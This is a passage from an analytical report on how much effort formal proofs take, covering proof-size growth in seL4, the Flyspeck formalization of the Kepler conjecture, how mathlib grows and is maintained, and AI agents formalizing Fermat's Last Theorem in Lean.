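The data covered 15,018 lemmas and about 215,000 lines of proof from six developments. Four were parts of seL4: the invariants of the abstract specification, the first refinement proof, and the access control and confidentiality proofs. The others were JinjaThreads, a formal account of a Java dialect, and a verified SAT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true. In all six, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. R² ranged from 0.69 for JinjaThreads to 0.94 for the seL4 invariants.

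If a project's proof length in lines is 0.25 times the square of the number of definitions in its statement, doubling the statement quadruples the proof. A statement with 200 definitions needs 0.25 × 200² = 10,000 lines, which would take one person eight months at 15,000 lines a year. A statement with 400 definitions needs 0.25 × 400² = 40,000 lines, which would take two years and eight months.

Doubling a small statement less than quadruples the proof, because real curves also have a linear term and a constant. *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, by Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues, fitted JinjaThreads with 0.12x² + 16.48x + 283.49, where x is the statement size. On this curve, going from 100 definitions to 200 multiplies the proof size by 2.7, and going from 250 to 500 multiplies it by 3.2. The factor gets close to four only when the statement is large, as a statement about a detailed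 world model would be.

In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025), Gernot Heiser, who co-wrote the seL4 papers, calls the quadratic growth intuitive. The work of proving an invariant depends on how much of the system's state can affect it and how much code can change that state, and both grow with the system. If ten operations must each preserve ten invariants, there are 100 things to prove, and with twenty of each there are 400.

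There are two reasons to discount these fits. First, the good ones depend on an adjustment that Matichuk and colleagues call idealising. People often write a lemma about something specific when the proof would work for anything of that kind, and the specific version brings in definitions that the proof never unfolds. The idealised size leaves those definitions out. In Blanchette and colleagues' analysis of JinjaThreads, this raises R² from 0.35 to 0.71. Second, the idealised size can be measured only after the proof is finished. Klein and colleagues argue that an engineer who knows the subject could prune most of the irrelevant definitions in advance. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

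The lemmas also aren't independent observations. A large lemma's proof size includes the proof sizes of the lemmas it depends on, so the 15,018 points contain much less information than 15,018 independent points would.

Blanchette, Matichuk and their co-authors repeated the analysis on the whole Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection that then held 215 Isabelle developments. Only about 50 had an R² above 0.7, and roughly half were below 0.5 or had too few lemmas to fit. The best fits were mostly in software verification, which gives some support to the original finding in its own field. But even among these, the coefficient of the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. For a statement with 100 definitions, that term alone ranges from 700 to about 213,000 lines. A quadratic may describe how a project grows once the curve has been fitted, but it is no use for estimating the effort of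 a project that hasn't started.

One of the failures, Psi_Calculi, is especially relevant to world models. It is a development about a family of formal languages, and nearly every lemma in it mentions the same large definition, which gives the language its meaning. Most of its lemmas therefore have almost the same statement size, whether their proofs are short or long. A theorem about an AI system's effects would similarly mention the whole world model, so statement size would probably not separate easy theorems from hard ones there either.

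### From a lemma to a whole system

Klein and colleagues combine the results. If proof length grows with the square of statement size, and effort grows in proportion to proof length, then effort should grow with the square of specification size. They caution that the results don't quite fit together, because the 2013 study measured specifications in lines, the 2015 study measured statements in definitions, and nobody has shown that the two measures are correlated.

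A curve fitted to single lemmas also counts shared proof more than once. Suppose two theorems rest on the same 30,000 lines of supporting proof and each needs 10,000 lines of its own. Each has a proof size of 40,000 lines, but the pair took 50,000 lines to write, not 80,000. The more a system reuses its own lemmas, the more the curve overstates the effort the next theorem will take.

Dividing a system into parts helps even more. Heiser calculates that if a specification of size S takes proof effort aS², then k equal parts take a(S/k)² each, or aS²/k in total. In the earlier example, a statement with 400 definitions needed 40,000 lines. Four parts with 100 definitions each need 2,500 lines apiece, or 10,000 in all. If the parts stay at 100 definitions as the system grows, the proof needs a steady 25 lines per definition, and growth is linear again.

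He calls this argument "vastly over-simplified". The parts need descriptions of how they fit together, and somebody has to prove that the whole works if the parts do. If those descriptions raise each part from 100 definitions to 150, the four parts together need 22,500 lines. The saving then disappears if the proof that joins them takes more than 17,500.

Not every system can be split into separate parts. Heiser doubts that modularity would reduce the proof effort for seL4, because its parts are too entangled. He jokingly calls a microkernel the "black gunk" left after the designers have taken out the easy parts. CompCert's passes are separate, but its effort totals can't confirm that proof effort grows linearly, because AbsInt does not say how much of the later effort went into the new passes.

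The alternative is to leave most of the system outside the proof, as in the device that switches between two secret networks. In *Towards proving security in the presence of large untrusted components*, Andronick, Greenaway and Elphinstone propose a general framework for building such systems. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an experimental helicopter that can fly without a pilot, uses seL4 to separate flight planning from ordinary Linux software. In a US military research programme, professional attackers with full control of the Linux part could not break out of it, though they had succeeded against the helicopter's earlier version. Klein and colleagues note that this proves nothing about security but suggests that the isolation is realistic.

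*Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement* (Cock, Klein and Sewell, 2008) describes the method behind seL4's refinement proofs. The method was designed to let several people work largely independently on a single proof, which reduces calendar time but not person-years.

### Why the proof-to-code ratio misleads

Comparisons of verified systems often rank them by lines of proof per line of code, and Heiser thinks the ranking is worthless. His example is a program that sorts a list of numbers. A proof might show only that the output has the right length and is in increasing order, but a program that ignored the values in its input and returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. The proof might also show that every number in the output occurs in the input, but a program that turned 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 would still pass. Full correctness also requires each number to appear equally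 often in both lists. The code is the same in all three cases but the proof gets longer each time, so a low ratio may just mean that the team proved less.

He collected full figures for six systems to replace a published table that gave only ratios. The sizes below are in thousands of lines. The last column, which is not his, divides the proof size by the square of the specification size. If the square law holds, similar methods should give similar numbers.

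| System | Proof method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | Interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 | 48 |
| SeKVM | Interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | Automated | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Anonymous system X | Automated | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 | 14 |
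| Anonymous system Y | Automated | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

In interactive proofs a person writes the steps, while in automated proofs a solver searches for them with hints from a person. seL4's proof-to-code ratio is three times SeKVM's, but the two are nearly equal once the comparison accounts for the square of the specification's size. CertiKOS still stands out, perhaps because its proof covers concurrency, which seL4's avoids. Among the automated systems, System X's proof effort looks high. Heiser suspects this is because the system is so small that the linear and constant terms of the curve outweigh the quadratic one.

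Automated proof takes less effort where it works. He estimates a fivefold advantage from lines drawn through a graph, though the figures for Ironclad and system Y suggest it is closer to threefold. He says solvers can handle only fairly simple specifications and have "a snowball's chance in hell" of verifying anything as complex as seL4 soon. He was not writing about AI systems that write interactive proofs.

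His case against the ratio is convincing for comparisons between systems, such as seL4's 27 and CompCert's 5.4. It is less convincing within a single system with one kind of property, where longer code tends to have a longer specification anyway. The square law he proposes instead is also uncertain. Six systems are too few to establish it, as he more or less admits, and he measures specifications in lines, whereas Matichuk counted definitions.

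### How much weight the growth rules can bear

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one group. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* lists the 2013 and 2015 studies as part of one research programme, run by the people who wrote the seL4 proofs. The archive analysis is broader, but five authors had written a third of the archive, and the most productive of them wrote JinjaThreads. The pattern could therefore reflect the habits of a few proof writers rather than a general property of proofs.

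The studies also cover only proofs written by people. The straight line relates lines of proof to person-weeks, which don't measure the work of a machine that writes a thousand lines overnight. The curve might apply better to AI systems because it concerns how much there is to prove, but an AI system may write longer or shorter proofs than an expert would.

All the measurements were made after the work was done, when the final size of the specification was known. That size is unknown at the start of a project, and the specification usually changes as the proof turns up mistakes. Klein and colleagues suggest starting with a curve from an earlier project and correcting it as the new proof grows. *Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* (2024) offers estimates that don't require a similar earlier project, but it was tried on one small kernel that was still being verified.

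Klein and his co-authors don't think a general formula relating specification size to proof effort is possible. They cite theorems such as Fermat's Last Theorem and the Kepler conjecture, which can be stated in a sentence but took mathematicians centuries to prove. A rule based on the size of the statement would have predicted almost no effort for either.

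## Flyspeck: the cost of formalizing one large proof

The Kepler conjecture is the claim that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, and Flyspeck, a project Hales directed, finished checking it by machine in 2014. Flyspeck should have been easier to forecast than seL4 or a world model, because the theorem would not change and a written proof already existed.

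### The proof that referees gave up on

The 1998 proof combined about 300 pages of text with a great deal of computing. Hales, Harrison and colleagues reported in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2009) that Hales's programs had more than 50,000 lines in several languages. Ferguson repeated many of the calculations with 137,000 lines of C. By comparison, one computer proof of the four-colour theorem used fewer than 3,000 lines.

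Twelve referees worked for years on Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture. In 2003 they reported that they were "99% certain" of it but could not verify all the calculations, according to experimentalmath.info's *Formal proof completed for Kepler’s conjecture on sphere packing* (2014). The full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification. Hales had announced Flyspeck in January 2003, partly to bypass the referees. The mathematician Reuben Hersh wrote that he knew nobody who believed the project would be completed, as Chow recalled in *Hersh on Flyspeck* (2014).

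### The four parts

The official account is by Hales, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. They give every ball a radius of 1 and describe a packing by the set V of its centres, so any two centres are at least 2 apart. The formal theorem is that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

number of centres within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + c·r².

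A ball of radius 1 has 1/r³ of the volume of a container of radius r, so dividing both sides by r³ gives the density on the left and 0.74 + c/r on the right. The term c/r allows for balls at the container's edge and approaches zero as the container grows.

The proof cuts space into cells around the centres, which reduces the question to one ball and its near neighbours. A neighbour at distance t, between 2 and 2.52, scores (2.52 − t)/0.52. The proof then only has to show that the scores never add up to more than 12. Twelve balls touching the central one score exactly 12, so a thirteenth can come closer than 2.52 only if some of the others move out. Any arrangement that broke this limit would correspond to a special kind of network, which Hales calls a tame graph. Computers list all the tame graphs and show that none can come from real balls. Flyspeck therefore had four parts: the text, the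 list of graphs, the calculations that eliminate each graph, and a large set of inequalities that the other parts rely on.

Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow formalized the list of graphs first, in Isabelle. Hales's original Java program started from a polygon and kept dividing its faces. Bauer and Nipkow rewrote it in Isabelle's logic and proved that its output includes every tame graph. The program runs faster if it abandons early the branches that cannot lead to a tame graph, but each rule for abandoning a branch needs a proof that it never discards a tame graph. They simplified the rules and let through some graphs that were not tame, since a later step would remove them. The work uncovered a bug in the Java program that had not affected the 1998 result but had made an early draft of the revised proof miss two graphs.

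The list of graphs also kept changing. Hales's original had more than 5,000, and the first formal version cut it to 2,771. When the revised proof changed the definition of "tame", the list grew to 18,762, and the program had to go through two billion graphs instead of 20 million. The team had to optimise the program before it could finish.

The proof eliminates the graphs with linear programs, which are systems of linear inequalities that a computer can solve. The true conditions on distances and angles are nonlinear, so the team replaced them with weaker linear ones. In a small example from Hales and colleagues, the conditions are x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Writing y for x² gives x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, and adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 6, a contradiction. In the real cases, an outside solver finds how to add up the inequalities, and the proof assistant HOL Light only checks the sum,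 much as CompCert checks its unverified graph colouring. For about half of the graphs, the linear conditions were too weak, so the software split the problem into cases. This produced 43,078 linear programs, which one computer can check in about 15 hours.

The nonlinear inequalities needed far more computing. There are nearly a thousand, with up to six variables each, and each must hold at every point of a box. HOL Light proves them by calculating with intervals. Suppose the claim is that x − arctan x is positive for x between 1 and 2. Over that range arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so subtracting the intervals shows only that the function lies between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't prove the claim. At the midpoint, x = 1.5, the function is at least 0.517 and its slope is at most 0.693. Its second derivative is at most 0.5 in size over the whole range, so moving up to 0.5 from the midpoint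 changes the value by at most 0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.409. The function is therefore at least 0.517 − 0.409 = 0.108 throughout, which proves the claim. When this method is too crude, the procedure cuts the box into smaller ones, and the team ended up with more than 23,000 separate inequalities.

HOL Light carries out every addition and multiplication as a logical deduction, which is much slower than ordinary arithmetic. Alexey Solovyev, who wrote the procedure, stored multiplication tables as theorems and used as few digits as each step allowed. The final run took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud, less than a week with 32 processors. A repeat at Radboud University took about 9,370 processor-hours. Getting the machine time this low took Solovyev a doctoral thesis and a lot of optimisation.

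### Joining two proof assistants

Nobody has run the whole proof in one place. In a single session, HOL Light proves only that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of graphs is complete.

The team proved the inequalities in many separate HOL Light sessions. To combine the results, they used a modified version of HOL Light that accepts a theorem from another session if a digital fingerprint matches. The fingerprint covers the theorem and every definition and axiom behind it.

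The list of graphs was harder to bring over. The Isabelle proof runs a compiled program and accepts the result, which HOL Light's kernel does not allow. The team therefore copied the statement of Isabelle's theorem into HOL Light by hand, with all its definitions, and left it as an assumption. They argue that this is safe because the theorem concerns a finite number of graphs with at most 15 nodes each, so in principle it reduces to a huge table of true and false values on which both systems must agree. The argument holds only if the copy is accurate, and neither proof assistant could have caught a copying error. In the critical retrospective *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2022) calls this hand translation the weakest link in the project.

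Definitions caused trouble within HOL Light too. The graph program and the text defined planar graphs differently, and the project had to prove the two definitions compatible. It also ended up with three slightly different libraries for handling lists. Groups building a world model in parallel would probably run into the same problem, with more at stake.

### Rewriting the argument

Hales recalls asking himself each week whether it would help more to formalize the existing proof or to revise the mathematics. He writes that revision was always the better choice until shortly before the end, partly because the proof was new and other mathematicians had not yet polished it as they usually would.

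The text of the proof had relied on readers to fill in steps. As Hales spelled them out, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal proposed a different way of dividing space into cells, which needed more cases and longer calculations but much less text. Hales rebuilt the proof around this method in a book, *Dense Sphere Packings*, which served as the blueprint for the formal proof. The team developed the book and the formal proof together, and gave each lemma a seven-letter code that appeared in both so they could still match the two versions after edits. They also made the chapters as independent as possible so that groups in Pittsburgh, Hanoi and elsewhere could work at the same time.

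Even the book was not detailed enough, so the team added an unpublished 84-page appendix. They corrected hundreds of small errors and a significant one in the hardest part of the original text. Since they had formalized a different proof, they could not claim that the 1998 version was free of errors. The seL4 team also changed what it was verifying, but it still ended up with the kernel it wanted to use.

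HOL Light also lacked much of the background mathematics. John Harrison built most of the libraries, including a theory of Euclidean space, convex sets and volume. In 2009 the libraries had a definition of volume but no good way to calculate it for the shapes in the proof. Apart from Harrison's work, the team proved only what it needed, because each new concept required its own lemmas. Hales had learned this early. He taught himself HOL Light over two years, according to a news article in *Science*. He then formalized the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed curve that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into two regions, but the final proof needed only a special case of it.

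### Twenty work-years, before and after

The advance estimate for Flyspeck was about 20 work-years. Hales, Harrison and colleagues repeated it in 2009, when they judged the project about half complete, although work on the text was still at an early stage. The account at experimentalmath.info gave the estimate as 20 years instead of 20 work-years, which made the project appear to have finished well ahead of schedule.

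The 2017 paper gives no total. In his retrospective, Hales puts the effort at "an estimated 20 work years", the same as his forecast. The match is some evidence that the forecast was accurate, but both numbers are his own estimates, with no published breakdown or record of hours. Between the two estimates, Hales replaced the partition of space, most of the text and all the nonlinear inequalities, so the match may be partly luck. I would be surprised if the true figure were 5 or 80 work years, but 15 or 30 seems quite possible.

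The project took 11 years and 7 months. Twenty person-years over that period averages fewer than two people working full time, although the 2017 paper has 22 authors. The proof scripts come to about half a million lines, or 25,000 lines per person-year, nearly three times the rate for the whole seL4 project. That doesn't mean the team worked three times as fast, because Hales wrote part of the proof with macros that produced long scripts from a few keystrokes. His line counts are therefore an even worse measure of typing than usual.

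With hindsight, Hales would change several things:

- He regrets verifying the old graph program, whose data structures made the proof needlessly hard, and thinks that nobody should verify code written without verification in mind. He wants someone to redo that part.
- Keeping the book and the formal proof in step took considerable effort. In a second version he would require software that generates the formal text from a restricted form of English.
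- The nonlinear inequalities still rely on methods from the 1990s, and he thinks that better ones might bring the whole check down to a single laptop.

He also writes that searching for existing lemmas took up much of the time spent writing proofs. He recorded about ten thousand of his own searches.

### Two other human projects

The odd order theorem, which Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963, states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is "solvable". Groups are algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and a solvable group breaks down into simple commutative pieces. The original proof took 255 pages, and mathematicians later simplified it in two books. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (2013) describes how Gonthier, Asperti and 13 colleagues formalized it in Rocq over six years. They had an advantage over Flyspeck because the proof used no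 computer calculation and they could start from the simplified version.

The two books' 250 or so pages became about 40,000 lines of formal proof, according to a paper quoted in *blow-up factor*, a thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. The contributor who quotes it puts the expansion at four or five times, close to the usual de Bruijn factor. But *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) reports about 150,000 lines and 13,000 theorems for the whole development. If both counts are right, nearly three quarters of the lines lie outside the part that the factor measures. Hales (2014), in *Developments in Formal Proofs*, likewise reports that most of the work went into algebra libraries and supporting software. Part of that work was choosing how to represent the mathematics. For example, the team treated most groups as parts of one larger group to avoid repeatedly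 translating between them.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment formalized an even newer proof than Hales's. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he wanted to be more certain of it. A group led by Johan Commelin finished the check in Lean 19 months later, in July 2022. They could build on mathlib, Lean's shared library, which helps explain the speed. The 19 months are calendar time, so they can't be compared with Flyspeck's 20 person-years.

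### Forecasting from a finished proof

Even with the theorem known and the whole argument on paper, a planner in 2013 could not have used the odd order figures to predict Flyspeck's length to within a factor of two. At 160 lines per page, the rate for the two odd order books alone, Flyspeck's 300 pages would have given a forecast of 48,000 lines. Including the libraries raises the rate to 600 lines per page and the forecast to 180,000. The actual figure was about 500,000. Part of the gap comes from Flyspeck's computer calculations, which the page count doesn't reflect, and part from different styles of writing proofs.

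The estimate in person-years was more accurate, if Hales's figures are right. But Hales knew the proof intimately, and by 2009 he had watched his team do half of the work. Nobody has comparable experience with a world model. Hales and Ferguson also spent 1995 to 1998 working out how to prove the inequalities, before there was anything to formalize, and the 20 person-years may not include that time. An estimate for guaranteed-safe AI that starts from Flyspeck's total has to add the work of finding the argument.

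## mathlib: the cost of building and maintaining a shared library

Much of the work on Flyspeck and the odd order theorem went into background mathematics that their proof assistants lacked. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, is meant to supply that background once, so that later projects can build on it. This can save a lot of work. *Growing mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) reports that in 2023 Terence Tao and others used mathlib to formalize a new theorem in combinatorics in three weeks, before they had submitted the paper.

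A world model would need the same kind of foundation. Teams modelling a power grid and a chemical plant would both need definitions of heat and energy, and they could not easily combine their proofs if those definitions differed. Mathlib avoids this problem by keeping one definition of each concept in a single library. Rothgang's reason for this is that any part of mathematics might be useful in combination with any other. But a change to a basic definition can break proofs anywhere in the library, much as a new invariant did in seL4.

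### Growth since 2017

Mathlib began in 2017 with code that Lean's developers had moved out of Lean itself. The 2022 theorem and contributor counts below come from Brasca's *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022), and the 2025 counts come from Rothgang.

| Date | Lines | Theorems | Contributors so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 140,000, without blank lines and comments | not reported | 73 |
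| September 2022 | not reported | 99,058 | 275 |
| October 2025 | 2 million, or 1.25 million without blank lines and comments | 230,000 | 650 |
| Mid-2026 | 2.3 million | not reported | not reported |

Excluding blank lines and comments, mathlib grew about ninefold, from 140,000 lines to 1.25 million. The second figure is a user's recount after *2 million* (van Doorn 2025) announced that the library had reached 2 million lines. That total included blank lines and comments, so comparing it with the earlier 140,000 would overstate the growth as fourteenfold.

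People who follow the library disagree about whether it grows linearly. Commelin (2021), in *mathlib growth*, saw "a pretty stable linear growth rate" in the project's graphs and used 25,000 lines a month as a typical figure. Van Doorn replied that the number of changes per month was rising. Between October 2025 and mid-2026 the library added roughly 30,000 to 40,000 lines a month, so growth has been somewhat faster than linear but far from exponential. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, still calls the growth linear and attributes this to strict human review, though he runs an archive that takes a competing approach.

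The number of contributors has grown faster than the monthly output. A user who analysed the project's history found that the number of people active each month was also rising, contrary to Commelin's suspicion that an old contributor left for every new one who arrived. A shortage of willing authors therefore doesn't explain the steady pace.

### How many person-years

There seems to be no published estimate of the person-years in mathlib, but there is an old one for a library of this kind. Around 2001, Wiedijk, in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, asked what it would take to formalize the mathematics that working mathematicians take for granted. He identified this with the undergraduate curriculum, which was almost the same at all six Dutch universities that taught the subject, and divided it into 12 subjects. Then he multiplied:

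Formalizing 12 subjects, each covered by a 400-page textbook at 3 kilobytes per page, would take about 140 person-years. This assumes that the formal text is four times as long as the textbooks (a ratio called the de Bruijn factor) and that each megabyte of it takes 2.5 person-years to write.

The first four numbers give about 56 megabytes of formal text. The last is a compromise between the rates of two earlier efforts. A project at his own university took about 3 person-years for 1 megabyte. Authors writing for Mizar, an older proof assistant with a large library, took about a month to write a 70-kilobyte article. Later revisions increased that by about half, to six weeks, which comes to about 2 person-years per megabyte.

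Wiedijk thought better software might lower the total, but he also thought his estimate could be too low, because some results that textbooks cover in a few lines can take a great deal of work to formalize. Work on the Jordan curve theorem in Mizar had already taken about 4 person-years and wasn't finished.

Three rough methods give a figure for mathlib as it stood in late 2025:

| Method | Calculation | Person-years |
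|---|---|---|
| Wiedijk's rate | 2 million lines of 30 to 50 characters, or 57 to 95 megabytes, at 2.5 person-years each | 140 to 240 |
| Rates from earlier projects | 1.25 million lines at between 25,000 a year (Flyspeck) and 8,800 a year (seL4) | 50 to 140 |
| People's time | 53 reviewers and about 600 other contributors, with guesses about their hours | 35 to 310 |

The third method's middle case assumes that each reviewer gave a quarter of their working time for five years and that everyone else gave a month. That makes 66 person-years from reviewers and 50 from everyone else, or 116 in total. The low case assumes a tenth of the reviewers' time for four years and a week from everyone else. The high case assumes half their time for six years and three months from everyone else.

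None of these is good evidence on its own. The first uses Wiedijk's rate, so it mostly shows that mathlib is one to two times as long as the library he planned. The second counts only the lines that survive, so it misses whatever people wrote and later replaced. I think 100 to 200 person-years is most likely, though 50 or 300 wouldn't surprise me. A total of 150 would equal about 19 people working full time for eight years, which is six or seven times the work that went into seL4.

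Despite that effort, mathlib is still incomplete. Brasca said in 2022 that it contained a lot of undergraduate mathematics and some at graduate level. Four years later, Ilin wrote that it lacks the definitions and theorems needed to formalize much of current research.

### Upkeep

Line counts leave out much of the work on a library. One user in Commelin's thread cited a change to the definition of a group that added 634 lines and removed 465, so it appears in the growth figures as 169 lines.

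*Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the community copes with such changes, which are very common. When someone renames a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months, and Lean warns anyone who uses it and points to the new one. The community also relies on linters, programs that look for code likely to cause trouble. Mathlib has 26 linters that check each command as people write it, and it uses others from the libraries it depends on.

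One linter warns against putting a rigid proof step after a flexible one, because a change elsewhere in the library can break such a proof. For example, a proof might call a general simplifier and then rewrite a particular expression in the result. If someone later adds a new simplification rule, the simplifier may remove that expression, and the rewrite then fails.

Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. A theorem that uses it can have a correct proof and still not mean what its author intended. A prototype linter flags such subtractions unless the author has assumed that a suitable quantity is positive.

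The largest upkeep task was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which could not read the old code. The program mathport translated what it could, and a small group rewrote the common proof commands. From late 2022 the community then ported about a million lines in 10 months, or roughly a dozen files a day. To keep that pace, people left notes wherever a faithful translation wasn't possible, and the finished library contained more than 5,000 of them. About 1,500 remained in 2025, two years after the port. Baanen and colleagues don't give the total hours, but a forecast based only on new theorems would have left out the port entirely.

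Smaller updates come every month, when Lean's developers release a new version. In Ilin's Lean Pool, an archive of separate Lean projects that AI agents maintain, one update stopped 44 of 59 projects from compiling, and a later one stopped 100 of 143. The mildest update broke 3 of 148, and the most recent broke 97 of 191. The agents repaired the projects. Ilin says AI wrote nearly all of the Lean Pool paper beyond its first page, so these figures deserve an independent check.

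The owners of a world model built on Lean could avoid the monthly repairs by staying on an old version, but they would lose access to new library results. Baanen and colleagues also warn that a project that falls too far behind may become unable to contribute back.

### Review as the limit

Every change to mathlib needs a person's approval, even though Lean has already checked the proofs. Reviewers consider whether a definition is general enough, fits with the rest of the library and will be usable by other people. Contributors submit changes as pull requests, which anyone can comment on. Only maintainers can accept a change, but experienced reviewers first recommend about one in three of those accepted.

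Mathlib had 25 maintainers in September 2022, and Rothgang counted 26 in October 2025. These counts suggest less growth than Baanen, Rothgang and colleagues describe when they write that the number is growing steadily and stands at around 30. Over the same three years, the number of contributors rose from 275 to 650. If the library grows by 400,000 lines a year, each maintainer is responsible for about 15,000 new lines a year. That is about 1.7 times the 8,800 lines of proof that the seL4 project produced per person-year, and most maintainers also have teaching or administrative duties.

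The pull request queue was a problem before AI systems wrote much Lean. Commelin told contributors in *PSA* (July 2022) that it had "sky-rocketed" within weeks and promised a lasting solution. By 2025, about 1,500 pull requests were open. Many were waiting for their authors or for other changes, and about 300 were waiting for review, with a median wait of around two weeks.

Those last two figures come from the Mathlib Initiative, a philanthropic programme that supports the library and calls the review queue the "primary constraint on Mathlib's growth". It planned to hire a professional editorial team and aimed to have 90% of review rounds answered within a week by September 2026. Mathlib's maintainers still make the final decision on changes, so the extra staff can only prepare more of them for the maintainers to review.

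It is hard to measure how much AI has added to the queue. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, a blog post, links the growing pool of open pull requests partly to AI coding tools, but gives no statistics over time, only maintainers' reports of more spam. The growth is easier to see outside mathlib, where a single AI-written proof in 2026 was half as long as mathlib. Ilin's archive held 3.2 million lines when he wrote his paper, and AI had written all or part of two-thirds of its projects. Lean Pool's own page, *lean-pool*, has since listed 14.9 million lines, more than six times as many as mathlib.

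AI systems could in principle review contributions to mathlib as well as write them. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested this on proposals that already compiled, so the only question was whether mathlib should accept them as they stood. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, reviewed 500 versions that maintainers had accepted and 500 that their authors had later revised or that were never accepted. It approved 92% of the first group but held back only 12% of the second. Its average accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for approving everything.

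The test is somewhat harsh, because some versions in the second group may have needed only a small fix. Stronger models have also appeared since. Still, Codex could read the surrounding library and the automatic check results, so missing context is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

### Libraries without human review

Several groups have proposed or built separate libraries so that mathlib's reviewers don't have to read all the AI-written Lean being produced. The most permissive proposal, by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, is called "merely true" because the library would require only that its contents be proved.

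| Library | Who writes it | Who reviews it | What happens when Lean changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | People, some with AI tools | People | People repair it |
| "Merely true" (proposal) | Mostly AI systems | Nobody, beyond automatic checks | Maintainers delete files that fail, and agents may restore them |
| Lean Pool | People and AI systems | Linters and a language model | AI agents repair it |
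| Tau Ceti | AI systems only | AI systems, using rules that people write | AI agents repair it before the update takes effect |

*Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* approves of having no human review but objects to the deletions, arguing that large parts of the library would regularly vanish. Lean Pool's record supports the objection. If most projects can fail in a single update, a library without prompt repairs could lose much of its content in a month. The losses could be smaller than the project counts suggest, though, because a failed project may contain only a few bad files.

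Review by language models isn't necessarily cheap either. Ilin reports a median price of $0.20 for 285 early reviews at Lean Pool, and the equivalent of $89 for six reviews by a newer version of the service. Nobody independently checked whether the verdicts were right.

Tau Ceti comes closest to what a shared foundation for world models might look like. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, are incubating it. People write and review the roadmaps for what to formalize, and AI systems do the rest. The AI reviewers have instructions to look for definitions that don't match the intended mathematics and for theorems that are true only because their assumptions can never hold.

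Tau Ceti's organisers accept that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first, but expect trust to come as more theorems build on the definitions and connect them to other parts of mathematics. The project follows mathlib's design decisions and will not submit its material to mathlib. Mathlib's contributors may adapt that material and propose it themselves, but it has to pass the same human review as any other contribution.

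## AI-written proofs in mathematics: measured time and cost

In earlier projects, people wrote proofs at rates of 8,800 to 25,000 lines per person-year. In August 2026, AI agents wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. By the end of November, AI systems had also settled two famous open problems and written those proofs in Lean. The companies involved have published how long the work took but little about what it cost, and even a short project can be expensive when thousands of agents work at once.

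### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Roughly, a solution would define an equation called the Frey curve. Wiles proved that this curve would have to correspond to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function. By a theorem of Kenneth Ribet, that modular form would belong to a family that has no members, so no solution exists.

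Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalization tools, wanted to find out whether Anthropic's model, Claude, could make progress on this proof. According to Anthropic, the first attempts began well but failed when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia research lab, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. These attempts produced about 7% of the finished proof, excluding automatically generated text.

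The project succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his Columbia colleagues had designed. The platform divides work into cards, each of which holds one theorem statement and later its proof. If an agent sees that theorem T would follow from A and B, it can post A and B as new cards and prove that T follows from them. Lean checks this proof quickly because it needs only the statements of A and B, not their proofs. Other agents can then work on A and B at the same time and split them into smaller statements. When an agent proves the last open statement that T depends on, the platform marks T as proved.

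The cards form a graph of what has been proved and what is still open, so an agent that loses track of its work can look up what to do next. Each card also has a description in ordinary language, which agents can search to avoid proving the same thing twice.

If A is false, the proof of T from A is useless, so agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes several near misses. On the ninth day an agent found a false statement, and within three hours the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it. On the last day a false lemma got past one reviewing agent, which had argued a case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample.

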